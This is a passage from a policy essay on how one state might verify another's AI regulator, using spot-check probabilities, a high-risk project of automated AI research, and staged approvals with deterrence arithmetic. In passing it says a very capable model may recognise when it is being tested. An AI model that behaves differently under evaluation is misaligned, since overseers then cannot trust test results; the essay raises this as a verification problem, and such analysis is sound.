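State B could accept approvals like this based on the paperwork and spot-check a few. Suppose the regulator approves 50 such projects a year and State B examines ten at random, with a check that catches 80% of bad ones. Using the earlier illustrative figures, State B would have about a 55% chance of finding at least one bad project in a year if the regulator was lenient, and about 9% if it was strict. If State B initially considered the two equally likely, finding a bad project in the first year would raise the probability that the regulator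 was lenient to 86%, while finding none in two years would lower it to 20%.

The spot checks are therefore useful even when the individual projects hardly matter, because State B learns about the regulator from them. But a good record on projects that save electricity, like the ordinary cases an auditor sees, is weak evidence of what the regulator would do under pressure.

### A high-risk project

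In the project that State A actually wants approved, AI agents would do most of the research on the next model. The harm could be severe and hard to reverse, so suppose State B will tolerate no more than a one-in-a-thousand chance that an approved project is bad. With the same 10% starting suspicion, State B's own check would have to catch about 99% of the bad projects that a lenient regulator let through, or about 91% of those that a strict one did. Nobody can test a very capable model that reliably, particularly if it may recognise the test, so State B should not accept the approval.

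State B's refusal to accept the approval does not stop State A. State B could start its own project, like the neighbour with the candles in Conitzer's example, or propose that both sides wait. Under the 1/r rule, a joint delay might need less assurance than an approval if the danger is great enough, and it would be easier to inspect.

If State A will not wait, State B could ask it to proceed in stages. State A's regulator would approve one month of work at a declared site with a fixed amount of computing. State B would run its own tests before the next month began, and the agents could not put a successor model to work until both governments had agreed. Smaller stages reduce what State A could gain by cheating in any one of them. If the project is worth 10 and the penalty for cheating is 10, deterrence requires a detection chance above 50%. If the project is divided into ten stages worth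 1 each, and cheating in any of them carries the same penalty, each stage requires a detection chance of only about 9%.

Staging works only if progress is fairly steady. If one month of automated research could produce a decisive lead, the gain from cheating in that month would be as large as before, and State B would again find out too late. The states would have to set the first stages well below the level at which either thought such a rapid lead was possible, and State A would have to accept that State B could delay its most important project. It might accept this if it could delay State B's project in the same way.
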